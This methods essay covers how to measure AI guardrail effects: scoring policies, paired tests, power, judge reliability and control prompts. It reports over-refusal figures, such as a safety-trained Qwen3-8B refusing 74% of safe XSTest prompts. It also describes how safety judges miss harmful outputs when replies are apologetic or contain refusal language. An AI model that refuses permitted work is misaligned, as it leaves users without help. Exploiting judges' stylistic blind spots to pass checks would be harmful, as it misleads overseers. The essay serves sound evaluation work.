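A written harm policy lists what the model must not produce. It is the easiest standard to apply to thousands of outputs because a second model can score them against it, but the score misses any harm the policy omits. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) points out that the elections category of Llama Guard 3 covers only false information about electoral systems and processes. A guardrail that stopped a model from writing manipulative campaign messages would therefore not improve the model's score under that policy. The paper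 also notes that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model may need different limits on political content, so one policy may not suit both.

User preference is the easiest standard to measure, because testers only have to show people two replies and ask which they like better. It reflects tone and usefulness, which harm policies mostly ignore. But users can prefer a confident wrong answer, and someone planning a fraud will prefer the reply that helps them commit it. Preference ratings also don't measure whether a reply did the user any good, which requires a trial with people.

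The same change can make an output better by one of these standards and worse by another. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to write counterspeech, a non-aggressive reply to a hateful message, with and without a safety instruction. One message claimed that Black people served no purpose in the civilised world. With the instruction, the model wrote that the statement was harmful and unethical and dehumanised Black people, and it urged a more just society. Without the instruction, it wrote that no scientific evidence supported the claim and that civilisation depends on culture, reason and cooperation.

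The guardrail improved this reply under a standard that requires condemning dehumanising language, but made it worse under one that requires countering the argument directly. Both replies pass a typical harm policy, so by that policy the guardrail had no effect.

### Scoring both kinds of error

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, so a test that counts only harmful answers would give this useless model a perfect score. To catch this problem, the tester also needs to count how often the model refuses prompts it should answer. Wang and colleagues therefore report the attack success rate alongside the share of benign queries that the guardrail blocks. That share would be 100% for a model that refuses everything.

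Real systems can come close to this. López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. They changed the model instead of adding a guardrail, but the scoring problem is the same. In the version that gave the fewest unsafe responses, their average share across three sets of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but needless refusals on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

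Training with ThinkSafe, an earlier method, left an average of 5.6% of responses unsafe on the same three collections, but led to needless refusals of only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. A score that counts only unsafe responses ranks ThinkSafe well below the version that refuses three-quarters of safe prompts.

The safe prompts in XSTest contain words or topics that usually appear in harmful requests, so they are more likely to reveal needless refusals. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale with automatically generated prompts that seem toxic but are benign. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of prompts on the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.

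Adding such pairs to the training data reduced needless refusals on the answerable half of a separate test set from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals on the harmful half also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. A tester who scored only the harmful half would have seen only the decline, although the average of the two success rates rose from 79.5% to 91.8%.

Any single score that combines unsafe responses and needless refusals depends on how much weight each error gets. In the cautious version of Qwen3-8B, unsafe responses fell by 26 percentage points and needless refusals rose by 72. With equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, the change is a net improvement only if one unsafe response is at least 2.8 times as bad as one needless refusal. An unsafe response may be that bad if it helps someone build a weapon, but not if it is a rude joke, so testers should publish both rates and let readers apply their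 own weights.

### Residual risk, utility and usability

Counting refusals misses replies that became vaguer or less accurate. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025) defines three quantities that together cover harm, lost quality and inconvenience. Let y be the model's raw output and y′ the output after the guardrail. The guardrail's decision π(y′) is 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it, and U is any quality score for the task.

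residual risk = P(π(y′) = 1, given that y′ is harmful)

utility impact = average of U(y) − U(y′)

usability loss = P(π(y′) = 0, given that y′ is safe), together with the average delay the guardrail adds

A filter that rejected everything would have no residual risk, but it would reject every safe output and destroy all the utility.

Kumar and colleagues describe residual risk as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it, but their formula gives the probability that the guardrail accepts harmful content once the model has generated it. Suppose a model writes something harmful on 4% of prompts and a filter lets a quarter of it through. The formula gives 25%, although users see harmful content on only 1% of prompts. The formula measures only the filter, while the probability they describe also depends on how often the model writes harmful content.

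Their "no free lunch" hypothesis is that any attempt to minimise residual risk necessarily costs utility or usability. To test it, they ran 22 configurations of guardrails on five collections of attacks and five of legitimate prompts. The configurations included open-source classifiers, commercial services, and general-purpose models with instructions to act as moderators. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines how many harmful items a guardrail catches with how many of its flags are correct, and has a maximum of 1. A selection of their results:

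| Guardrail | F1, harmless prompts that look harmful (PHTest) | F1, harmful prompts (SAGE) | F1, attacks (WildJailbreak) | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Guardrails AI | 0.917 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.35 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 1.0 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.909 | 1.3–1.5 s |
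| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.895 | 7.9–8.6 s |

Azure's filter has the opposite problem from a model that refuses everything. It scored perfectly on the harmless prompts because it flagged almost nothing, even among the harmful ones. With more detailed instructions, GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts but scored slightly lower on harmless ones, which is the expected trade-off.

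The results show that none of the systems tested was best at everything, but not that every improvement makes something else worse. In the researchers' own figures, Enkrypt AI's service scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten collections and was also faster. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so this comparison needs independent confirmation. The scores also measure only whether each guardrail sorted prompts correctly. Utility impact is defined by how much worse the replies become, which the scores don't measure.

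The trade-off may also depend on what the guardrail inspects. *Safe responses matter* (2026) blames filters that check only the input for needless refusals in models that handle both images and text. It reports that OutGuard, a filter that checks the model's output, greatly reduced needless refusals without missing more attacks. That would be a real improvement, but the evidence comes from OutGuard's own developers.

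### When an answer gets worse without a refusal

Bonaldi and colleagues directly measured the loss of quality. Their study is from 2024 and used a small model, but its design is still useful. They chose version 0.1 of Mistral Instruct 7B because its developers had apparently given it no safety training. To check, they sent 113 unsafe prompts to versions 0.1 and 0.2. Version 0.1 gave unsafe replies to 57% of them and version 0.2 to 18%, which suggested version 0.2 had safety training that its documentation didn't mention.

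The guardrail was a short system prompt that told the model to assist with care and respect and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. The model replied to 227 messages from a white supremacist forum, both with and without this prompt. Seventeen graduate-level volunteers then rated a sample of the replies on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 285 ratings of each quality.

The replies scored 3.04 for cogency (the amount and logic of their supporting arguments) with the guardrail and 3.38 without it, a statistically significant difference. Scores for politeness, suitability and factual information were almost the same. When the prompt asked for counterspeech without saying which part of the message to attack, the gap in cogency was larger, with scores of 2.78 with the guardrail and 3.53 without it.

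Automatic measures on 1,626 replies were consistent with the volunteers' judgments. A model trained to rate counterarguments gave average scores of 3.86 with the guardrail and 4.00 without. OpenAI's moderation classifier, converted to a scale on which 1 is safest, gave 0.989 with the guardrail and 0.985 without. A developer who chose a standard after seeing the results could have reported either that the guardrail made replies safer or that it made them less convincing.

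The safety scores were nearly perfect without the guardrail, so it had little room to improve them. The study therefore shows that a safety instruction can weaken replies on a task where the model was already behaving well, but it provides much less evidence about tasks on which the model often misbehaves. It also tested only one model and one instruction, in English, and the raters were not experts in counterspeech.

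Later work raises doubts about automatic safety scores for this task. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) compared 360 generated replies with replies by trained staff of non-governmental organisations. A classifier for offensive language gave high scores to every group of replies, probably because counterspeech has to restate the hateful claim it answers. Even the staff's replies averaged 0.745 out of 1. The researchers also found that revising the generated replies didn't make them less safe. But they didn't compare a model with and without a safety instruction, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 result.

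### How a guardrail can distort its own score

A guardrail can change which prompts the model answers and how it words the replies, and either change can invalidate the measurement. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) gives detailed examples of both. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer Korean. The share of replies with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then gave versions of the model further training, either for safety or to include the warnings that financial advice requires.

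Apart from one version that Han only prompted, these were changes to the model's weights rather than guardrails. But any guardrail that makes a model refuse more or write differently can cause the same measurement problems.

#### Scores computed only on answered prompts

Han used 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. The text of these questions doesn't give enough information to answer them, so the correct response is "unknown". A model that names somebody anyway can choose the person who fits a stereotype or the person who doesn't. Testers often report the stereotyped share, which is the percentage of answers that fit the stereotype, excluding "unknown" responses.

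| Response | After style training | After style and safety training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unknown (correct) | 6,519 | 7,416 |
| Stereotyped | 1,397 | 535 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 223 | 40 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 148 |
| Stereotyped share of answers | 86.2% | 93.0% |

Safety training removed 62% of the model's stereotyped answers and an even larger proportion of its counter-stereotyped answers. The stereotyped share therefore rose, which made the model look more biased by that measure.

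The two percentages were calculated on different sets of questions. The model answered 1,620 questions before safety training and 575 after it, including 564 that it answered both times. On those 564, the share of stereotyped answers was 93.4% before training and 92.9% after, so the apparent increase came from the questions the model stopped answering. This comparison still doesn't show that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because the training affected which questions it answered both times.

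Han separates the two influences with an exact formula. Let A be the share of questions the model answers, L the stereotyped share of those answers, and S = A × L the share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the change in S is

S₁ − S₀ = L₀ × (A₁ − A₀) + A₁ × (L₁ − L₀)

Between the original model and the version with style and safety training, the first term was −9.56 percentage points and the second was about +0.4, so nearly all of the improvement came from answering less often. The answer rate also affected the result in the other direction. Style training alone, which had nothing to do with bias, raised the answer rate by an average of 0.8 points over three training runs. Control versions trained on the same prompts with the original long replies answered 1.5 points less often than the original model.

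Leaving out unanswered prompts can also make a guardrail look better than it is. Suppose a model's answers score 9 out of 10 on 60 easy prompts and 6 out of 10 on 40 sensitive ones, for an average of 7.8. A filter that blocks all 40 sensitive prompts raises the average for answered prompts to 9 without improving any answers. To avoid this, testers should keep every prompt in the calculation and decide in advance how to score a refusal. If all 40 refusals are needless and each scores zero, the average falls to 5.4.

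Testers also need to specify the format of the test. Han had decided beforehand that the safety-trained model should respond "unknown" at least 93% of the time. Across ten equally defensible orderings of the answer options, the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, so the same model passed under two orderings and failed under the other eight.

#### Detectors that depend on wording

Han also measured how often the model gave warnings based on Korean industry rules for selling investments, such as a warning that investors may lose their principal. Each version of the model answered 48 prompts three times. This produced 456 checks per version, each for one warning in one reply. Two programs searched for the warnings, a strict one that followed the wording of the rules closely and a loose one that accepted a broader range of phrases.

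| Version of the model | Warnings found by strict detector | Warnings found by loose detector | Loose detector's finds that the strict one also found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 27.6% | 36.4% | 67.5% |
| Style training | 6.1% | 14.0% | 43.8% |
| Prompted | 94.1% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Style training, then training to give warnings | 94.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% |

The detectors agreed well on some versions and badly on others. Style training removed 78% of the warnings by the strict detector's count and 61% by the loose one's. The detectors also ranked the prompted version and the version trained to give warnings in opposite orders, although the strict detector's counts for the two differed by only two warnings.

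Small differences in phrasing caused some of the disagreement. In the original model's replies, the strict detector found 14 warnings that the loose one missed. Thirteen concerned the investor's responsibility for the decision and used a word order that the loose detector couldn't match. Han didn't validate either detector against human readers. Han also acknowledges that the surviving records can't prove which model version produced each set of replies, so the figures are weaker evidence than the KoBBQ results.

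A short reply also has less room for warnings. When the models chose their own length, style training reduced detected warnings by about 22 percentage points. Han then asked the original and style-trained models for replies of a set length. The gap between them was 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and undetectable at 100 and 200. A guardrail that only shortened replies could therefore remove required warnings. Length did not explain why the detectors disagreed, because their agreement was about the same at every length within both the original and style-trained versions.

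Specialised safety classifiers can have a similar weakness. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that several of them treat refusal language as a sign of safety even when the rest of the reply is harmful. A guardrail that adds such language could therefore raise its score without making replies safer.

### Using models as judges

People can recognise a warning or a harmful answer however the model phrases it, but they are slow and expensive. For large tests, researchers often use a language model as the judge instead.

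On clear questions of safety, model judges often agree with people fairly well. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs. GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, and many of the disagreements were over borderline cases. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model judges with three people on 80 samples and found that the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

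Model judges are less reliable on softer qualities such as empathy. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with delusions or in distress. It measured their agreement with people using Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was between 0.74 and 0.86 for safety but between 0.17 and 0.57 for empathy. Such a judge could detect that a guardrail had removed harmful answers but miss that it had made the remaining ones cold and unhelpful.

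Judges also disagree when the standard is unclear. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six model judges score about 350 replies. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges mostly didn't. A better judge alone would not resolve this disagreement, though a written policy on financial advice might.

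Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the replies into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On the regulated topics, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Alpha was so much lower because nearly all the verdicts were the same. If two judges each labelled a random 1% of replies unsafe, they would agree on 98% of replies by chance. Testers should therefore report a chance-corrected measure as well as the raw agreement. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a judge is accurate. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on these topics matched 100% of the time, apparently because it gave every reply the same verdict.

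#### Errors that differ between the two arms

An error-prone judge can still get the direction of a guardrail's effect right, provided its error rates for aligned and misaligned outputs are the same with the guardrail on and off. Suppose a judge flags 80% of misaligned outputs and mistakenly flags 5% of aligned ones. If the guardrail reduces misaligned outputs from 20% to 10%, the share the judge flags will fall from 20% to 12.5%. The judge detects the improvement but measures it as 7.5 percentage points instead of 10.

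The more serious problem is a judge whose errors depend on the guardrail. Suppose 10% of outputs are misaligned with or without the guardrail, but the guardrail makes the model more apologetic. If the judge catches 90% of misaligned outputs in the ordinary style and only 60% in the apologetic style, the measured rate will fall by a third, from 9% to 6%, even though the actual rate hasn't changed.

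Several studies suggest that an output's style can affect judges' safety verdicts. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested the effect of apologies, citations, offers of other help and extra length, and concluded that judges are not robust to such features. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open-source safety judges on outputs in different styles and measured how many unsafe ones they missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that small stylistic changes can substantially increase the number of harmful outputs that judges miss.

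#### Blind re-scoring

To check for this kind of bias, the tester can mix the outputs from both arms, remove anything that identifies the guardrail, and have several judges score them in random order. People should also label a random sample from each arm, so the tester can compare the judges' error rates with the guardrail on and off. A single agreement figure for the whole test could hide a large difference between the two arms.

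Blinding only partly works when a filter always uses the same refusal message, because the message reveals which arm the output came from. Testers can score those refusals by a fixed rule, based on whether the model should have answered the prompt, and have judges score only the other outputs.

Evaluators should calculate the guardrail effect separately for each judge. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) did this for a safety method that modifies the model. People agreed with the main judge on more than 92% of 1,280 samples, and the researchers then re-scored the results with Llama Guard. For one model, the attack success rate under Llama Guard was 2.26% with the paper's method and 6.03% with a rival method. In a second test condition, the rates were 4.61% and 4.65%. The researchers count both results as confirmation, but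 a difference of 0.04 percentage points is too small to support a claim of improvement.

Agreement between several model judges is also weaker evidence if they share a bias. If they all treat an apology as a sign of safety, a majority vote will repeat the mistake, and only the human labels can reveal it.

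## Comparing the same prompts with and without the guardrail

In a paired experiment, the tester runs every prompt with the guardrail off and again with it on, then compares the two scores for each prompt. Because both conditions use the same prompts, neither can score better just because its prompts were easier.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a guardrail for clinical questions. It was an instruction telling the model to list the evidence present and missing, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient. In an interim analysis, the runs with and without this instruction had used largely different questions, so Afrasyab replaced them with 1,200 new pairs, in which four models each answered the same 300 questions both ways.

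### Running the experiment

1. Before any runs, write down the guardrail's exact text or settings, the prompts, the alignment outcome, the judge, the main comparison and the number of prompts. Put a dated copy in a public registry.
2. Freeze the model version, the rest of the system prompt and the sampling settings.
3. Run both arms in the same period, switching between them in random order, so that an unannounced update to the model affects both.
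4. Remove anything that identifies the arm, shuffle the outputs, and have the judge score each one on its own.
5. Sort the prompts into four groups: aligned both times, misaligned both times, repaired by the guardrail, and spoiled by it.
6. Carry out the planned analysis, and label any other analysis as exploratory.

Registering the judge in advance matters because the measured effect can depend on the judge. Afrasyab had named GPT-5.4-nano as the main judge. By its labels, unsafe overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 percentage points before rounding. By the labels of a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, the drop was 13.1 points, so someone who chose the judge after seeing both results could have nearly doubled the reported effect.

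Three physicians also reviewed samples of the responses without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. GPT-5.4-nano flagged every response that most of them judged unsafe, but also 45% of those that most judged safe, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The blinding was probably imperfect, because the instruction made models organise their replies under headings such as "evidence missing".

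The plan should also measure both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Afrasyab's main outcome counted a refusal to diagnose as safe even when the case contained enough information, so it could not detect a loss of correct diagnoses. A secondary analysis of complete cases found that correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% with the guardrail.

### Testing the difference

Let b be the number of prompts whose outputs the guardrail repaired, c the number whose outputs it spoiled, and n the total number of prompts. The guardrail effect is (b − c) ÷ n. If the guardrail makes no difference on average, each output it changed is equally likely to have been repaired or spoiled. McNemar's test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if that assumption is true. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value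 is below 0.05.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on the same 20 problems. The new method fixes eight of the old one's errors and introduces one. If each of these nine differences were equally likely to favor either method, the chance of an 8–1 or 9–0 split in either direction would be 2 × (9 + 1) ÷ 512, or about 0.04. The other 11 problems don't enter the calculation because both methods got them right or both got them wrong.

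For larger numbers, testers often use an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Evaluators then look up χ² in the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom to get a p-value. The invented test of 1,000 prompts had 30 repairs and 28 spoiled outputs, so χ² is 1 ÷ 58, or 0.017, and the p-value is 0.90. A guardrail with no average effect would produce a split at least this uneven about nine times in ten.

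A confidence interval is more useful than the p-value, because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the differences on individual questions. For scores of 0 and 1, the standard error is approximately

SE = √{[(b + c) ÷ n − ((b − c) ÷ n)²] ÷ n}

In the example, the standard error is √[(0.058 − 0.000004) ÷ 1,000], or 0.76 percentage points. The 95% interval is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.76, which runs from −1.3 to +1.7 points. Although the guardrail changed 130 outputs, this result doesn't establish whether it improved alignment overall. It doesn't establish that the guardrail was useless either, since the interval includes a gain of 1.7 points, about a quarter of the available headroom.

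The picture is much clearer if the tester analyses the harmful and ordinary prompts separately:

| Prompts | Repaired | Spoiled | Guardrail effect | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful (200) | 30 | 0 | +15.0 points | +10.0 to +20.0 |
| Ordinary (800) | 0 | 28 | −3.5 points | −4.8 to −2.2 |
| All (1,000) | 30 | 28 | +0.2 points | −1.3 to +1.7 |

Either one-sided split would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. A tester who had planned both comparisons would learn far more from the same 2,000 runs.

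The exact test cannot give a significant result with fewer than six discordant pairs, because even five repairs and no spoiled outputs give a p-value of 2 ÷ 32, or 0.06. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) skipped the test when there were fewer than five such pairs. It also calculated intervals by Newcombe's method, which is more reliable than the formula above when the counts are small.

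If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the 1,000 outputs in each arm as separate samples, the interval would widen to between −1.9 and +2.3 points, and narrowing it again would take about twice as many prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar difference in 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, where the unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

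### How many prompts a test needs

Before running a test, the tester should decide how small an improvement would still matter and whether the test could detect it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that researchers often require at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest effect that meets this requirement:

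minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(share of discordant pairs ÷ n)

The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The expected surplus of repairs over spoiled outputs has to be about 2.8 times the square root of the number of discordant pairs. With 58 discordant pairs, the surplus has to be about 21, or 2.1 percentage points on 1,000 prompts.

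If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, as in the example, a test would need roughly these numbers:

| Real guardrail effect | Discordant pairs needed | Prompts needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 points | 29 | 510 |
| 2 points | 66 | 1,140 |
| 1 point | 264 | 4,550 |
| 0.5 points | 1,060 | 18,200 |
| 0.2 points | 6,600 | 114,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. Confirming a gain of 2 in 1,000 would take 114,000 prompts. Nobody is likely to run that many, and few developers would care about a gain that small.

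Testing a guardrail that flips many verdicts in both directions also requires a larger sample than testing one that flips few. In one comparison from the video study, 18 of 200 questions favoured one method and 17 favoured the other. Because the methods differed on 17.5% of questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more. In other comparisons from the study, the methods differed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a gain of 3.0 points in one of those was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points in a noisier comparison.

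The minimum detectable effect is used to plan a test, and an observed difference below it can still be significant. With 58 discordant pairs, a surplus of 16 would be significant, but a guardrail whose real effect was that size would often fall short of significance in a new test. In a borderline example Kotawala gives from a leaderboard, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the usual approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. The benchmark would need about twice as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

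Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut for planning paired tests. Many sample-size calculators assume separate samples, so users may multiply the result by one minus the correlation between the arms to correct for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives about half the number of prompts required. For example, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% with a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 prompts, but the shortcut gives 515.

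### Repeated runs and related prompts

Miller's formula shows how much it helps to run each prompt several times in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₀² ÷ K₀ + σ₁² ÷ K₁) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the effect to detect, and K₀ and K₁ are the numbers of runs per prompt with the guardrail off and on. The terms σ₀² and σ₁² measure how much the score varies between runs of the same prompt. The term ω² measures how much the guardrail's effect differs from one prompt to another, and running each prompt more times doesn't reduce it.

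In Miller's example of a comparison on 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once in each arm lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at about 6.6 points. After a few runs per prompt, new prompts are usually a better use of the money.

Ten runs of each of 100 prompts still count as 100 prompts, not 1,000. The tester should average the runs for each prompt in each arm, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the 100 differences. McNemar's test doesn't suit these averages because it needs a single yes-or-no score for each prompt in each arm.

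Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a single token determines the score. If a guardrail raises the chance of an acceptable token from 60% to 90%, the most probable token is acceptable both times, so a test at temperature zero shows no change. If the guardrail raises the chance from 45% to 55%, the same test can show a jump from 0% to 100%. Temperature zero also rounds every prompt to a pass or a fail, which can make the results noisier. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variation between questions.

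Related prompts are another source of false precision. Test sets often include paraphrases or translations of the same request, and a guardrail tends to treat them alike. The remedy is a clustered standard error:

SE = (1 ÷ n) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of the deviations in the cluster)²]

If the guardrail changes the scores of related prompts by similar amounts, their deviations from the average change add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

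Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the invented test were 100 requests, each in ten paraphrases that always got the same result. The interval would then run from −4.5 to +4.9 points. Afrasyab's main result would still show an improvement after a similar correction. The guardrail improved the result in 348 pairs and worsened it in 52, but these pairs came from four models answering the same questions. Even if the four answers to each question counted as one, the interval would be about 19 to 31 points.

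### Improved and worsened cases

The paired experiment estimates the net effect without bias even when outputs are random, but it can't always determine how many cases the guardrail made better or worse. Consider again the prompt that a model answers acceptably 50% of the time without the guardrail and 90% of the time with it. Each column below is consistent with those two figures:

| Without guardrail → with guardrail | Fewest made worse | Independent runs | Most made worse |
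|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable → acceptable | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Unacceptable → acceptable | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Acceptable → unacceptable | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Unacceptable → unacceptable | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The net gain is 40 points in every column, but the share of cases made worse can range from 0 to 10%. In general, if p is the chance of an acceptable reply without the guardrail and q is the chance with it, the share made worse is at least p − q, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. More runs give better estimates of p and q but don't narrow this range.

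The 5% for independent runs isn't the true share either because, as with coupled generation, the figure depends on how the random draws in the two arms are related. So a second run without the guardrail might also have spoiled some of the 28 outputs counted as spoiled in the invented test.

This problem mostly affects guardrails that use instructions or rerouting. For an output filter, the tester can score each withheld reply and its replacement, and count exactly how many replies the filter improved or made worse. If an input filter always blocks a particular prompt, the replacement is a fixed refusal. If that refusal is unnecessary and the model would have answered well 70% of the time, the filter makes the output worse in 70% of cases.

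When the guardrail is an instruction, the tester can instead count how many prompts became more likely to get an acceptable reply and how many became less likely. The tester can estimate these chances by running each prompt repeatedly with and without the instruction, without assuming anything about the sampler. The counts are also more useful to a developer, who can look for a pattern in the prompts that became riskier and rewrite the instruction.

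### Control texts

An instruction can affect a model for reasons unrelated to its subject, because it also makes the prompt longer and may give the model a role or a format to follow. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found that, in 17 models, instructions about persona or format substantially changed internal processing, while safety instructions barely did. Larger internal changes also tended to go with larger changes in behaviour. If a guardrail begins "You are a careful assistant" and asks for numbered reasons, its effect may come partly from the persona and the numbering.

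Extra arms can separate these influences. For an instruction not to diagnose patients when information is missing, a tester might add:

| Text in place of the guardrail | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| A neutral description of the clinic, equally long | Whether the guardrail does more than any added text |
| An instruction to use metric units | Whether it does more than any added instruction |
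| An instruction always to give a definite diagnosis | Whether the model responds to what the instruction says |

The unrelated instruction serves as a distractor, a technique Das Antar and colleagues also used. The deliberately wrong instruction also tests the scoring. If it raises the safety score as much as the guardrail does, the judge is probably scoring something other than safe behaviour. But the wrong instruction isn't a fair baseline for the size of the guardrail effect, because it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

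Afrasyab used two such controls on 480 of the pairs, both of which kept the guardrail's four section headings. The neutral version asked the model to say whether the information was sufficient and then answer, without telling it to hold back or commit. The other version told it to commit to a definite answer. Unsafe overconfident answers made up 46.7% of answers with the standard prompt, 37.7% with the neutral version, 22.9% with the guardrail and 79.8% with the instruction to commit. The judge was clearly not just rewarding the headings, since the three prompts that shared them had rates from 23% to 80%.

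Afrasyab attributes 9.0 points of the guardrail's 23.8-point effect on these pairs to the structure and 14.8 to the instruction to hold back. The 9.0 figure probably overstates the effect of structure alone, because the neutral version still included the question of whether the information was sufficient, which is an important part of the guardrail. A version with four headings on an unrelated subject would have been a stricter control.

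*Mind the GAP* (2026), which tested whether models make forbidden calls to software tools, also used an opposing instruction. One version of the system prompt ended with a warning to check that each action was authorised, another ended with encouragement to use every available tool, and a neutral version had no added text. If results differ between the safety and neutral versions, the cause could be the warning's content or the longer prompt. The two added texts are similar in length, but any difference in results between them combines the effects of the warning and the encouragement.

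### Checking that the guardrail did what it was meant to do

A manipulation check measures whether an intervention had its intended immediate effect, separately from whether the outcome improved. A tester can read a filter's log to see whether it fired, but has to check an instruction by looking for the requested behaviour in the outputs. With Afrasyab's guardrail, the share of replies that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%. But the share that identified the evidence Afrasyab had removed rose only from 8.3% to 19.4%, so the models became more cautious without becoming much better at spotting what was missing.

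*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), also known as *Alignment Backfire*, reports a failed check. Each simulation placed ten characters, all played by a language model, in a closed facility whose managers made increasingly coercive demands over 15 turns. The guardrail was an English safety text of about 200 tokens at the start of a character's instructions. Characters without the guardrail received no text in its place, so the design did not control for the effect of adding text.

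In the last of four studies, Fukui ran 80 simulations with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, in English and Japanese, giving the safety text to all ten characters or to none. To pass the manipulation check, characters with the text had to use at least 20% more protective language, such as appeals to dignity or offers of support, than characters without it. Both models had passed in a small pilot, but the check failed in all four conditions of the main experiment.

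The main outcome was an index of group "pathology", which rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective language. Hedges' g expresses the change in standard deviations, and a negative value means that the index fell:

| Model and language | Protective language, with text ÷ without | Change in index (g) | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 1.00 | −1.21 | 0.012 |
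| GPT-4o-mini, Japanese | 0.74 | −0.50 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, English | 1.17 | −0.62 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Japanese | 0.99 | −0.14 | 0.75 |

Only GPT-4o-mini in English shows a clear change. Its protective language did not increase, so most of the fall in the index must have come from less sexual content or less private monologue. The safety text prohibited sexual content, so the model may simply have followed that instruction.

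The check may also have measured the wrong thing. Fukui describes the text as an instruction for characters to protect vulnerable people, but the published wording consists mostly of instructions to decline harmful requests, treat everyone with respect and voice reservations. A model could follow all of these instructions without using many more protective words.

Fukui was right to keep all the runs in the analysis, because dropping those that failed the check would have left groups that differed in more than the safety text. The experiment still estimates the effect of adding this text, but it doesn't show how the text works. Fukui acknowledges that the causal pathway is unclear, treats the proposed explanations as hypotheses, and can't fully rule out that the text had no influence on these two models.

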